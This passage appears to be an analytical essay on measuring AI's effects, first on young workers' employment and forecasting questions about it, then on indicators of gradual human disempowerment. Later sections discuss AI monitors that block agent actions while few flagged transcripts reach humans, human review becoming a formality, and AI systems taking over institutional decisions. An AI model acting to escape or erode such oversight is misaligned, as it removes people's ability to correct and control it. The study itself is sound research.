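Unlike the scientists who attribute heatwaves, labour economists have no tested simulation of a world without the cause, so they look for workers whom AI has barely affected and use them as the counterfactual. The method is called difference-in-differences:

effect = change in exposed jobs − change in less exposed jobs

For young workers, this gives −11 − 10 = −21 percentage points. Dividing instead of subtracting gives the 19% gap. Anything that affects both groups equally cancels out, but the result measures AI's effect only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without AI.

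The method also assumes that AI doesn't affect the comparison group. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in warehouses, and AI causes five to move from exposed jobs to warehouses. Exposed employment falls by 5% and warehouse employment rises by 5%, so the estimated effect is 10 points even though everyone still has a job.

Remote work is the main rival explanation. Jobs that AI can do are often jobs that people can do from home, and managers may prefer not to train beginners at a distance. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They found that moving from an occupation with fairly low AI exposure to one with fairly high exposure (two standard deviations) predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires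 who were junior. The same move in exposure to remote work predicted a similar fall. When they put both into one regression, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence linking graduate unemployment in 2026 to remote work. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to their analysis, the estimated decline in the most exposed jobs shrank only from 18 to 15 points. Brynjolfsson's team thinks the disagreement comes from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payrolls. Lambert and Schindler also defined "junior" by role, while the replication used age.

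Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes a bigger difference, halving the estimate from 18 to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates, education and remote work together gives a fall of 8 points, with a 95% range from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of 3. But adjusting for education may hide some of AI's effect, because AI may be replacing the knowledge that people learn at university. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without the education adjustment as a range.

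Their best evidence for AI as the cause resembles a climate fingerprint. Anthropic publishes data on how people use its AI system, Claude, including whether they hand over a task or work through it with Claude. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly handed over tasks, but not in those where they mostly worked with Claude. The link between handing over tasks and falling employment weakened steadily with age and almost vanished for workers over 50. Remote work doesn't obviously explain that difference.

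There is also evidence of a general slowdown. EIG's *Smells Like Teen Unemployment* reports that unemployment among 15-to-18-year-olds rose by 4 points from its post-pandemic low, compared with 1.5 points among recent graduates. AI is unlikely to explain the rise among teenagers. This weakens any claim based on graduate unemployment alone, but it matters less for the payroll gap, which already subtracts any slowdown shared by both groups. A slowdown could still widen the gap if exposed jobs depend more on hiring people in their early twenties, as jobs requiring a degree tend to. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree.

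The size of the gap also depends on the dataset. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed jobs fell 13 points behind the least exposed in the ADP records but only 2 points behind in the American Community Survey, a much broader government survey. The range for the survey estimate, from a 5.5-point fall to a 1.1-point rise, includes zero. The two datasets match closely for professional, information and financial services, and differ most for education, health and public administration.

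*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026) used official records that combine data from employers and employees. In the industries and states most exposed to AI, employment of 22-to-24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. This supports the direction of the ADP result, but Tucker describes the drop in hiring as immediate. Since only 3.7% of firms reported using AI almost a year after the release, an immediate drop suggests that something besides AI contributed, or that firms cut hiring in anticipation of AI.

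### Whether anyone can compute a risk ratio

A risk ratio for AI displacement divides the probability of unemployment with AI by the probability without it. Recent graduates' unemployment rate was 7.3% in summer 2026. Dividing that by the 2022 rate of 6.3% gives 1.16, which would suggest AI raised the risk, but dividing it by the 2024 rate of 7.8% gives 0.94, which would suggest AI lowered it. Neither is a true risk ratio, because neither year represents a world without AI. Older graduates are a better comparison group, but Fairlie and Wu found no significant difference between them and recent graduates, so a ratio calculated that way would have a range that includes 1.

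An estimate close to an attributable fraction already exists for remote work. Allwork.Space's *Remote Work May Be To Blame For Gen Z’s Entry-Level Hiring Crisis* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York linked jobs that can be done remotely to as much as 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic. AI could still account for more than the other 36%, because the two fractions can overlap. Earlier research suggests that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt AI, so some job losses may have required both causes and would count toward both fractions.

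The European Central Bank also concluded in 2026 that the evidence could not yet separate AI from remote work, according to *The Capability Transfer* (2026). Climate researchers decline to publish a ratio when their observations and models are incompatible, and by that standard economists shouldn't yet publish one for AI.

### What employers say

Managers presumably know why a job disappeared, but they may blame AI because that probably sounds better to investors than admitting to weak sales. In a British Standards Institution survey of more than 850 executives, reported by Jacobs, 39% said that AI had already led to cuts in entry-level roles. But the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, quoted by Fairlie and Wu, argued that AI had been a scapegoat, because until December 2025 it wasn't good enough to do the jobs firms were cutting. *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn't Happened* (Roosevelt Institute,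 2026) also describes companies using the story of AI-driven job losses to justify layoffs.

Even sincere managers have to guess what they would have done without AI. For *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms. The managers expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, especially of beginners. The researchers describe these as perceived, not measured, effects. They also cite a German study that found no statistically significant link between AI exposure and young people's employment after accounting for remote work and the recession, and that attributed the decline mainly to the recession.

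Rost and Stephany did isolate one influence on managers' choices in part of their survey. They asked each manager to imagine needing extra capacity, and randomly assigned whether the work was standardised or required judgement. Managers were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner when the work required judgement. This is good evidence about which jobs are at risk, though it comes only from choices about an imaginary vacancy.

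Counting layoffs that employers blame on AI has a more basic fault, which is that it misses reduced hiring, the source of most of the gap among young workers. For example, if an insurance company stopped replacing claims processors who left, the count would not change.

Attribution therefore can't settle a question about displacement. Difference-in-differences remains the best tool for studying the cause, but a reasonable change of control variables can halve the estimated effect. The comparison between exposed and less exposed jobs can still serve as an indicator, though not as evidence of the cause.

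### A displacement question

Of the rules tested, only a 12-month average, a fixed baseline and a comparison within one dataset work for AI and jobs. With these, we can ask questions such as "Will the employment gap for young workers in AI-exposed occupations average 25% or more in 2028?"

| Part of the rule | Wording |
|---|---|
| Indicator | ADP employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, divided by their employment in the other three fifths; the gap is one minus this ratio |
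| Baseline | Both employment figures equal 100 in November 2022 |
| Average | Mean of the twelve monthly gaps from January to December 2028, rounded to one decimal place |
| Exposure groups | As in the August 2026 edition of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, even if later editions change them |
| Resolution source | Stanford's public AI Economic Indicators, as published on 31 March 2029; later revisions don't count |
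| Missing data | If any of the twelve months is missing, the question is annulled |
| Cause | The answer doesn't depend on whether AI caused the gap |

It is uncertain whether the gap will average at least 25% in 2028, as the threshold requires. If it stays at its June 2026 level of 19%, it will clearly fall short. If it continues to widen at the previous year's pace, it will average about 28%. To reach 25%, it would have to widen by about 3 percentage points a year.

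Annulling the question is better than switching to another source, because the American Community Survey showed a gap about a sixth as large over the same two years. The Stanford team publishes its results by occupation every month, so an outsider could recalculate the gap using the original exposure groups. But job titles are missing for about 30% of the sample, and the payroll records are private, so nobody outside the project can check the underlying count as several groups can check a global temperature. A second question based on the official records Tucker used would be a partial safeguard. It would need its own threshold because those records are classified by industry instead of occupation.

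Forecasters who also want to predict the cause could ask whether the team's estimate for the most exposed jobs, adjusted for interest rates, education and remote work, will differ from zero at the 95% confidence level. In August 2026 it did not. If it later does, that would strengthen the case that AI is the cause but not prove it, because some other change could be affecting the same occupations.

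The main question has a similar weakness. A recession concentrated in office work could push the gap past 25% even if AI contributed nothing, so a forecaster's probability of a yes would have to include the chance of such a recession.

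## Whether AI disempowerment has an indicator like global temperature

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, notes that no widely accepted metrics exist for human influence over institutions. Employment is easier to measure, since economists can count the young people on a payroll even when they disagree about why the number fell. What a good indicator of influence would have to measure depends on how people might lose it.

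### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments broadly give people what they want, partly because people control them deliberately, through actions such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but more because institutions can't run without people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, so companies have to make things people want, and consumers have money mainly because employers need their work. States need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers to spread it, which limits how much damage it can do to them.

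AI could weaken this need in all three systems at once. Companies could use AI instead of people, and AI systems could take over writing songs and spreading beliefs. States could replace soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, with autonomous weapons that might not refuse. Nobody has to plan this, because a company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't.

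Fixing one system can also make another worse. Taxing AI companies to pay every citizen an income would replace lost wages, but it would make citizens dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

### Objections and replies

When earlier machines replaced workers, most found other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may be different because it may eventually do nearly all cognitive work, including the new jobs, whereas looms and calculators took over narrow tasks. This is a prediction about technology, and *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that the gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress. The objection is fair, because even without a sudden jump in capabilities, the argument depends on AI improving until it can replace people in most roles.

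Owning the AI companies might not be enough for people to keep their influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Millidge, who points out that English landowners entered the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. That loss is also hard to date, since a historian could choose the Reform Act of 1832, the repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846 or the Parliament Act of 1911.

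Another objection is that voters would notice and stop the process. Kulveit and colleagues expect the companies that benefit to spend money on shaping politics and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. But the tobacco example also supports the objection, since many governments eventually restricted smoking.

*preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, questions how well institutions serve people to begin with. If they already serve people badly, the feedback that is supposed to correct them may already be failing. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions serve people fairly well. Measuring the change requires a baseline, but nobody recorded human influence before AI the way ships recorded sea temperatures.

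### What makes temperature a good indicator

Global temperature works as a single indicator because physical theory ties it closely to its main cause, the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. Many harms, such as heatwaves and heavy rain, get worse as the temperature rises. A degree is also the same everywhere, so researchers can average readings from different places.

Even climate has a second possible indicator, the Earth's energy imbalance, which Forster and colleagues call a "crucial integrative measure" of the planet's heating and the pace of climate change. The two are physically linked, with temperature like the water level in a bath and the imbalance like the rate at which the bath is filling. A world at 1.4°C would keep warming if its imbalance were 1 watt per square metre, but not if it were zero. If emissions fell to zero, the imbalance could shrink for decades while the temperature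 stayed near its peak, so whether the climate seemed to be improving would depend on the indicator chosen.

Most proposed indicators of disempowerment measure how much people use AI, which is more like measuring emissions than temperature. Emissions figures are useful because scientists know roughly how much warming each tonne causes. Nobody knows how much influence people lose when AI drafts another tenth of the world's contracts, and it may be none. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* similarly objects that many proposals don't distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them.

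Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) assumes that institutions lose 8% of their capacity a year. That loss alone would halve their capacity in about eight years. The paper also tests rates from 3%, which would halve it in about 23 years, to 15%, which would halve it in about four. The 8% figure comes from research on outsourcing and on people who rely on AI, not from measurements of governments.

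### Labour's share of income

Labour's share of GDP is the part that pays for people's work. In the United States it has stayed around 60% for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues, who think it could gradually fall towards zero. Many countries already publish this figure, which is a big advantage over the other candidate indicators.

The stability of labour's share over that century is also a reason to doubt it as an indicator of influence. During the same period, Black Americans in the South gained an effective right to vote, and union membership rose to about a third of American workers before falling to about a tenth. Labour's share hardly moved despite these large changes in who had influence. It could also stay at 60% while managers kept their salaries but approved whatever an AI system recommended.

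Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring AI's share of GDP, separately from labour and capital. Suppose a law firm replaces $1 million of salaries with an AI subscription costing $100,000 and keeps the remaining $900,000 as profit. Whoever defines the measure would have to choose whether AI's share is the $100,000 the firm pays or the $1 million of work the AI replaced.

### Decisions that nobody reviews

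The share of important decisions made without human review comes closer to measuring influence, but it depends on how decisions are counted and weighted. Suppose an AI system approves 10,000 small loans averaging $3,000, while a committee of bankers approves 100 large ones averaging $2.7 million. The AI system makes 99% of the decisions by number but 10% by value. The directors who chose the AI system also made one decision that shaped all 10,000 of its approvals.

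Anthropic has published figures on the AI agents doing its own research and engineering. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that the company examined more than a billion of their decisions from August 2026, and that an automatic monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 went to a human. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged transcripts at one or two per thousand. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which at most about one in a million went to a human.

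This counts only cases that the safety system escalated, so it doesn't show that humans have almost no control. Employees also read some of what their agents produce, but they can't easily read all of it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that doing so would take even non-technical staff half of their working week.

A human review can also be a formality. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests planting examples that reviewers ought to reject and seeing whether they do. If people review 90% of decisions but catch only 20% of the planted errors, one could put the effective share at

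0.9 × 0.2 = 18%.

A commenter on the post points out that such a test does not account for the reasons organisations fail to act on problems they have found, such as fear of liability. It is still the most promising candidate, because it measures whether a person could have changed the result. Running it across a whole economy would require planting errors in banks, courts and ministries, and many of them would presumably refuse.

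### The share of AI research that Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates the company's research and development tasks from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without a human. At AL4, Claude "leads", which means it can do most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at that level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

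The index measures AI use. A laboratory director who gives brief instructions to forty researchers has more influence than a scientist working alone, and nobody would call the director disempowered. The index would be evidence of disempowerment only if supervisors could no longer understand the work or stop it.

The cut-off also makes the change look more sudden than it may have been. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved a quarter of the work to AL4. The headline figure also depends heavily on the chosen level, since more than 90% of the work in August was at AL3 or above, where AI at least "collaborates".

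Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and, according to Business Today, acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Outsiders have had some access to the company's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the nonprofit METR concluded Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But that conclusion is hard for anyone else to check because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

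### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tried to measure disempowerment itself, for one person in one conversation. They call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't truly their own or their actions go against their values. Using AI doesn't by itself make someone disempowered under this definition. For example, someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but is not disempowered.

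The researchers started with 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe". It mostly rated the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what people truly value or what they did afterwards.

Severe potential to distort someone's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000. Some conversations also showed signs that harm had actually occurred, such as users regretting that they had sent a message Claude wrote. These signs indicated distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. Both figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret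 taking advice may never return to say so.

Small rating errors matter when the rates are this low. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. If the model wrongly rated 0.05% of conversations as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the conversations it rated severe.

The overall rate also depends on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those on software, which made up about 40% of all conversations. If programmers started using Claude twice as much, the overall rate would fall even if the rate for each subject stayed the same. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations on which users had sent feedback, but this may also reflect a change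 in who sent feedback.

The study's definition is also too narrow to track Kulveit's scenario. It counts prisoners as empowered if they see the situation accurately and act on their own values. In principle, a whole population could do well on this measure while its government ignored them. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe the loss in that paper as more permanent and structural.

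### Counting who can decide

Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring power over collective decisions by counting decisive coalitions, the groups that can settle a choice if their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would leave it unable to decide. On a board of five people that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. If AI systems took two of the five seats, only one of the ten would consist entirely of people. Moon and Boudreaux would track the distribution, size and membership of such coalitions. In the end state of their model, a single minimal coalition decides everything.

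This measure responds to a change in power and can be used in many kinds of organisation. It works best where decision rules are written down. But a minister who signs whatever an AI system drafts still holds the deciding vote. Moon and Boudreaux recognise that AI can also gain power by shaping which options reach people, but measuring that would require knowing which options the AI left out.

### Combining indicators into one index

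Because every candidate indicator misses something, some researchers want to combine several. In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose an index of how much power companies, governments and other groups have to shape AI. Experts would decide what it includes using the Delphi method, which involves repeated rounds of anonymous feedback. But the index would measure some people's power over others, so it could rise even if AI systems had taken no power from humans as a whole. *Survivor Governance Risk Index (SGRI)*, a white paper from a little-known group, proposes an index to track whether automation is eroding the social and economic base that political participation depends on.

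Whether an index of AI disempowerment crosses a threshold can depend on how its components are weighted. Suppose researchers score a country's loss of human influence from 0 (none) to 100 (complete), and in some future year the economy scores 70, culture 50 and the state 25. A country counts as disempowered if its index is above 50. With equal weights, the index is about 48, so the country does not count as disempowered. If the economy has twice the weight of each of the other two, the index is about 54, and it does.

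| Method | Index | Above 50? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 48.3 | No |
| Economy one half, culture and state one quarter each | 53.8 | Yes |
| State one half, economy and culture one quarter each | 42.5 | No |
| Equal weights, geometric mean of the influence that remains | 51.7 | Yes |

All four calculations are defensible. Equal weights make sense if nobody knows which system matters most. The economy could deserve more weight because money buys political and cultural influence, or the state could because it makes the laws and commands the army. The geometric mean multiplies the three remaining shares (30, 50 and 75) and takes the cube root, so a heavy loss in one system lowers the result more than it would with an ordinary average. The United Nations has used a geometric mean for its Human Development Index since 2010, for much the same reason.

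If the index rises by 1.5 points a year, moving from equal weights to the economy-heavy version brings the crossing forward by more than three years. The OECD handbook that Kim and colleagues follow recommends testing how sensitive an index is to such choices. Here culture scores exactly 50, so its weight doesn't affect whether the index is above 50. With ordinary averaging, the index is above 50 whenever the economy's weight is more than 1.25 times the state's, which is true of about 44% of all possible weightings. An honest report would therefore leave open whether the index had crossed 50 that year.

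### Separate limits

The planetary-boundaries framework, which Johan Rockström and colleagues introduced in 2009, is an alternative to relying on a single indicator. It sets separate limits for nine processes, including climate change, the loss of species and the use of fresh water, each with its own units. In 2023, Katherine Richardson and colleagues concluded that the world had crossed six of the nine limits, and they could do so without converting the measurements to a common unit.

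Separate limits would also reveal changes that an average can hide. In the invented example, suppose the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. The economy's score improves from 70 to 55, but the state's worsens from 25 to 40 because citizens depend on the state for that income. The equal-weight index stays at 48.3, although a lot of power has moved to the state.

Someone still has to choose each limit, and there is little evidence about how much human influence can be lost before harm begins. Reporting the number of limits crossed also brings back the weighting problem, because "six of nine" is itself an index that weights every process equally and counts a narrow crossing as much as a huge one.

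### One hidden factor or no common unit

If people lost influence over the economy, culture and the state together, one number might summarise the loss quite well. Kulveit argues that a loss in one system makes losses in the others more likely, which is a reason to expect them to happen together. The number would estimate what statisticians call a latent factor, a hidden quantity that several indicators reflect. Researchers already summarise AI capabilities in this way. The notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe one such method, which combines many tests into a single score per model, even when few models have taken every test.

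How much one factor can explain depends on how closely the indicators move together. If *k* indicators all have the same correlation *r* with one another, the best single factor explains a share

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

of their variation. With three indicators, that is 93% at a correlation of 0.9 but only 47% at 0.2, not much better than the 33% for three unrelated indicators.

A high correlation could easily mislead, though. Any quantities that rise steadily for ten years will correlate strongly, and AI use might be driving them all. A more convincing test would compare countries with similar AI use to see whether those where people lost more economic influence also lost more political influence.

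Others doubt that influence can have a common unit. In a World Bank paper, *Measuring Empowerment in Practice*, Alsop and Heinsohn (2005) call empowerment relational and conclude that it should be measured with locally defined variables, because the people and relationships involved differ between countries. A vote in a Swiss referendum and a strike at a Korean shipyard are both forms of influence, but there is no standard way to convert one into the other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale from 0 to 1 for human agency, but only as shorthand, and does not specify how influence is distributed. A score of 0.5 could mean that everyone has half as much say as before, or that half the population has none.

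For now the doubters have the better case, because nobody has the data that would reveal a common factor. Even if one were found, a threshold would still have to be chosen. Governments could choose 1.5°C because scientists had studied what happens to reefs, crops and coasts at different levels of warming, but there is no comparable research on what happens to a society at different levels of human influence.

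## Writing a question about gradual AI disempowerment

In August 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published a question about whether AI would cause an "administrative disempowerment" by 2030. The question came from interviews described in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). The interviewers asked 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predictions) which events would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

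One expert described a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people "out of control of their own destiny" in an important area of administration, for instance by blacklisting them. The expert would also have required the event to cause significant harm and meet with an inadequate response, but the final rules leave out both conditions.

### The five triggers

Any one of these events, in a single country, is enough for a yes:

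| What AI systems do | Minimum scale | Minimum duration | Comparison FRI gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block people from all or much of their money | 1% of the population, or assets worth 0.5% of GDP | 1 year | UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 |
| Stop citizens of a liberal democracy from voting | 5% of those of voting age | One national election | About 2.5% in the US can't vote because of a felony conviction |
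| Restrict travel | More than 3% of residents | 3 months | 81,000 people were on the US No Fly List in 2016 |
| Restrict the internet, or lawful parts of it | More than 10% of the population | 3 months | None |
| Legally restrict access to some housing or jobs | More than 5% of citizens | 1 year | About 0.2% of Americans are on a sex offender registry |

Some triggers are much easier to reach than others. The No Fly List would have to grow about 120-fold to cover 3% of Americans. But 1% of Britons is about 670,000 people, and British banks froze more accounts than that in 2019/2020. One person can have several accounts, and many of the freezes presumably ended within months. Even so, ordinary anti-fraud software could bring a country close to the money trigger without anyone thinking that people had lost control of their institutions.

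The internet trigger is even looser. Suppose a video site uses AI to guess users' ages and hides violent but lawful videos from anyone who seems to be under 18. If people under 18 make up a fifth of a country's population and most of them use the site, a literal reader could resolve the question as yes.

### The forecasts and a complaint

In July 2023, eight superforecasters gave the event an average probability of 16%, and five experts who were worried about AI averaged 37%. FRI later put the question on public platforms as part of a series listed in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024). On Metaculus, the forecast for *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* was 7.9% in January 2025, from 16 forecasters. Manifold's question with the same title was at 34% in both March and December 2025, though the market was so small that the price may have stayed the same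 because nobody traded.

FRI's money trigger counts only AI systems that somebody in the country deploys or contracts. Manifold's version drops this condition, so a foreign payment company's software could trigger a yes on Manifold but not under FRI's rules.

A commenter on Manifold objected that the criteria were far from what most people would call administrative disempowerment, which sounded more like AI taking over a national government through manipulation, blackmail or force. The complaint about the name is fair, but the commenter's version would also miss the gradual outcome. Ministers could sign whatever an AI system drafts without anyone blackmailing them, while every citizen keeps a bank account, a passport and a vote.

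FRI intended the question as an early indicator of extinction risk, not as a measure of gradual disempowerment, and there is little evidence that it works even for its intended purpose. On average, the superforecasters thought a yes would multiply the risk of extinction by 13. Nearly all of that increase comes from one of the eight, who raised their estimate a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%. The other seven hardly changed their estimates on average. A reader of FRI's summary also pointed out that a warning shot might lower the risk by making governments take it seriously.

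### What "responsible" would have to mean

Most of the triggers require AI systems to be "responsible" for the restriction, but the rules don't define the word. Suppose British banks use AI to freeze the accounts of 700,000 people, just over 1% of the population, for a year. If clerks approved each freeze after a ten-second look, traders could disagree about whether the AI or the clerks were responsible.

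Someone might instead count only the freezes that wouldn't have happened without AI. If bank staff using older methods would have frozen 500,000 of the accounts anyway, AI added 200,000, or 0.3% of the population, and the answer becomes no. Proving this would take a model of how banks would behave without AI. Climate scientists can at least test their counterfactual models against past weather, but nobody has a tested model of how a bank behaves.

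Power can also pass to other people. In an interview with Qureshi, a researcher warns that AI could help a small elite gain de facto control over political and economic decisions. If a government told its software to remove opposition supporters from the electoral roll, those citizens would lose their votes because of a human decision. Whether AI counted as responsible would depend on how the question was worded.

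The most practical definition is probably that AI is responsible for a decision if nobody reviewed the individual case before the decision took effect. An auditor could check this in the bank's records. But a clerk who has ten seconds per case would still count as a reviewer, so the audit would also have to include planted errors to test whether clerks catch them.

### Commitment without a known threshold

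It would be useful to ask when gradual disempowerment will become unavoidable, since it may be visible only when it is too late to reverse. Answering that would take a theory of how the process sustains itself. Glaciologists can make claims of this kind about Thwaites Glacier because they have such a theory for its retreat. AI forecasters don't have one for disempowerment, as an eight-week debate that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2023 shows.

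Eleven of the participants were worried about an AI catastrophe by 2100 and eleven were sceptical. The two groups' median probabilities that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 were 88% and 90%. But when FRI asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Some of this gap may come from different readings of "main force", but it is still hard to see how groups whose median answers are 405 years apart could agree on a point of no return.

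Within a single institution, a point of no return is easier to define. Imagine a tax agency that starts using AI when it has 1,000 assessors who can do the work unaided. It stops hiring, and 100 of them leave each year. To go back to working without AI, it would need 400, and each remaining assessor can train one recruit every five years. With *n* assessors left, and ignoring further departures, the return takes

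(400 − *n*) / (*n*/5) years.

The agency would need three years to recover with 250 assessors, five years with 200 and fifteen with 100. Its staff falls to 200 assessors after eight years and 100 after nine, so the recovery time triples in a single year. Taxpayers would not notice, because the AI would still be processing their tax returns.

An auditor could therefore declare that the agency had passed the point where it could return within five years. Nobody can do the same calculation for a whole country. Kulveit's account of losses spreading from one system to another gives the direction of the change but no threshold at which it becomes self-sustaining.

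A public declaration could also be self-defeating. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) describes a "prevention paradox", in which a high forecast leads people to act and so prevents the outcome. If a panel declared disempowerment unavoidable and the government responded by rehiring thousands of officials, the panel might look foolish even though its declaration had helped.

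Sempere also points out that forecasters have little reason to bet on outcomes that would make their winnings worthless. Suppose a trader believes there is a 50% chance of permanent disempowerment, but expects money to be worth only a fifth as much to her if it happens. A "yes" share bought at price *p* gains her 1 − *p* if she is right and loses her *p* if she is wrong, so she breaks even when

0.5 × 0.2 × (1 − *p*) = 0.5 × *p*.

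This gives a price of about 17 cents, and anyone who read that as a probability would put the danger at a third of her estimate. Play money or points avoid most of this distortion, as long as forecasters still care about them.

### Temporary and permanent handovers

A government that lets AI take over decisions can always describe the arrangement as temporary. A question modeled on climate "overshoot" would cover how the government could take those decisions back and how quickly. A legal right to do so is the weakest answer. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, noted in an interview with Wiblin that once-absolute kings ended up as figureheads. British monarchs still formally have the right to refuse a law, but none has used it since 1708.

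Having enough trained people is better evidence, and the tax agency's return time is a simple measure of it. A drill in which staff decide a sample of cases without AI is better still. An agency that completes 60% of its normal work in the drill could plausibly return within a few years, but one that completes 15% has little basis for calling its dependence on AI "temporary".

A drill tests whether people could take the decisions back, but they may not want to. Citizens who get their tax refunds in an hour may vote against anyone who proposes a return to six weeks. People disagree about whether such voters have lost their influence or are using it, and no drill can settle that. A rule can only measure whether the handover has lasted and whether people could still end it.

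### Who would decide

The climate and geological cases suggest several kinds of judge:

| Who decides | Advantage | Problem with this question |
|---|---|---|
| A standing panel whose summaries governments approve, like the IPCC | Governments find the result hard to reject | It takes years, and ministers who rely on AI would approve the wording |
| The authors of a report, as with coral reefs | Quick | They choose the threshold and then judge whether the world has crossed it |
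| A formal vote, as with the Anthropocene | A clear result | It would probably reject any single date |
| A resolution council | It can judge a question that has no data source | Its members may know no more than the forecasters |

The last problem is that a council wouldn't necessarily have more information than anyone else on a question about the risk of a permanent AI takeover. *AI safety forecasting questions*, the list that proposed such councils, acknowledges this. It proposes using a council to estimate quantities such as the share of GDP that goes to salaries, which experts can estimate better than most forecasters.

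A single judge is easier to arrange than several. Manifold's *Impact of AI has significantly, and discontinuously, increased the concentration of power or wealth* relies on its creator, who plans to settle it personally by looking at pay gaps, media coverage and other evidence. The question requires a "discontinuous" increase, which makes the judgment easier but excludes gradual change.

Judges who work inside the affected institutions pose a particular problem, because they would be ruling on whether their own decisions still matter, possibly with advice from the AI systems in question. Investors at a16z crypto have proposed letting language models settle prediction markets, with the model and its instructions fixed when trading opens. This might suit a question about rainfall, but in a question about disempowerment, an AI system would be judging whether AI systems had taken over decisions.

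If somebody sets the thresholds in advance, we can use published data to decide whether a loss has happened, so a council is more useful for estimating whether the loss will last.

### A draft question

A question can avoid choosing limits by asking for a number, as Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, how much democracy will there be?* (2024) does. But its five-year period starts when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, and people also disagree about when that will have happened. The following draft uses calendar dates and separate limits: "Will people in Britain have lost much of their influence over the country's institutions by the end of 2035, and will the loss last?"

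| Part of the rule | Wording |
|---|---|
| Wages | Employees' pay as a share of GDP, from the Office for National Statistics |
| Democracy | The liberal democracy index of V-Dem, a research project that scores countries using expert ratings |
| Human review | The share of tax, benefit and visa decisions that a person reviews, times the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, from a yearly audit starting in 2028 |
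| Baseline | The 2015–2019 average for wages and democracy; the 2028 audit for human review |
| Dataset version | The latest version on 31 May of the year of each answer, with the baseline taken from the same version; later revisions don't count |
| Crossing | On 30 June 2036, yes if the 2033–2035 averages of at least two indicators are 25% or more below their baselines |
| Provisional answer | If yes, a council of nine people publishes its probability that the loss will last, after seeing the results of a drill without AI at the three agencies |
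| Final answer | On 30 June 2046, "lasting" if the 2043–2045 averages of at least two indicators are still 25% or more below their baselines; otherwise "temporary" |
| Lost source | If one source ends, both of the others must meet the limit; if two end, annul the question |
| Council | Nobody who works for the British government or an AI developer; members write down their estimates before discussing them |
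| Cause | The answer doesn't depend on proof that AI caused the change |

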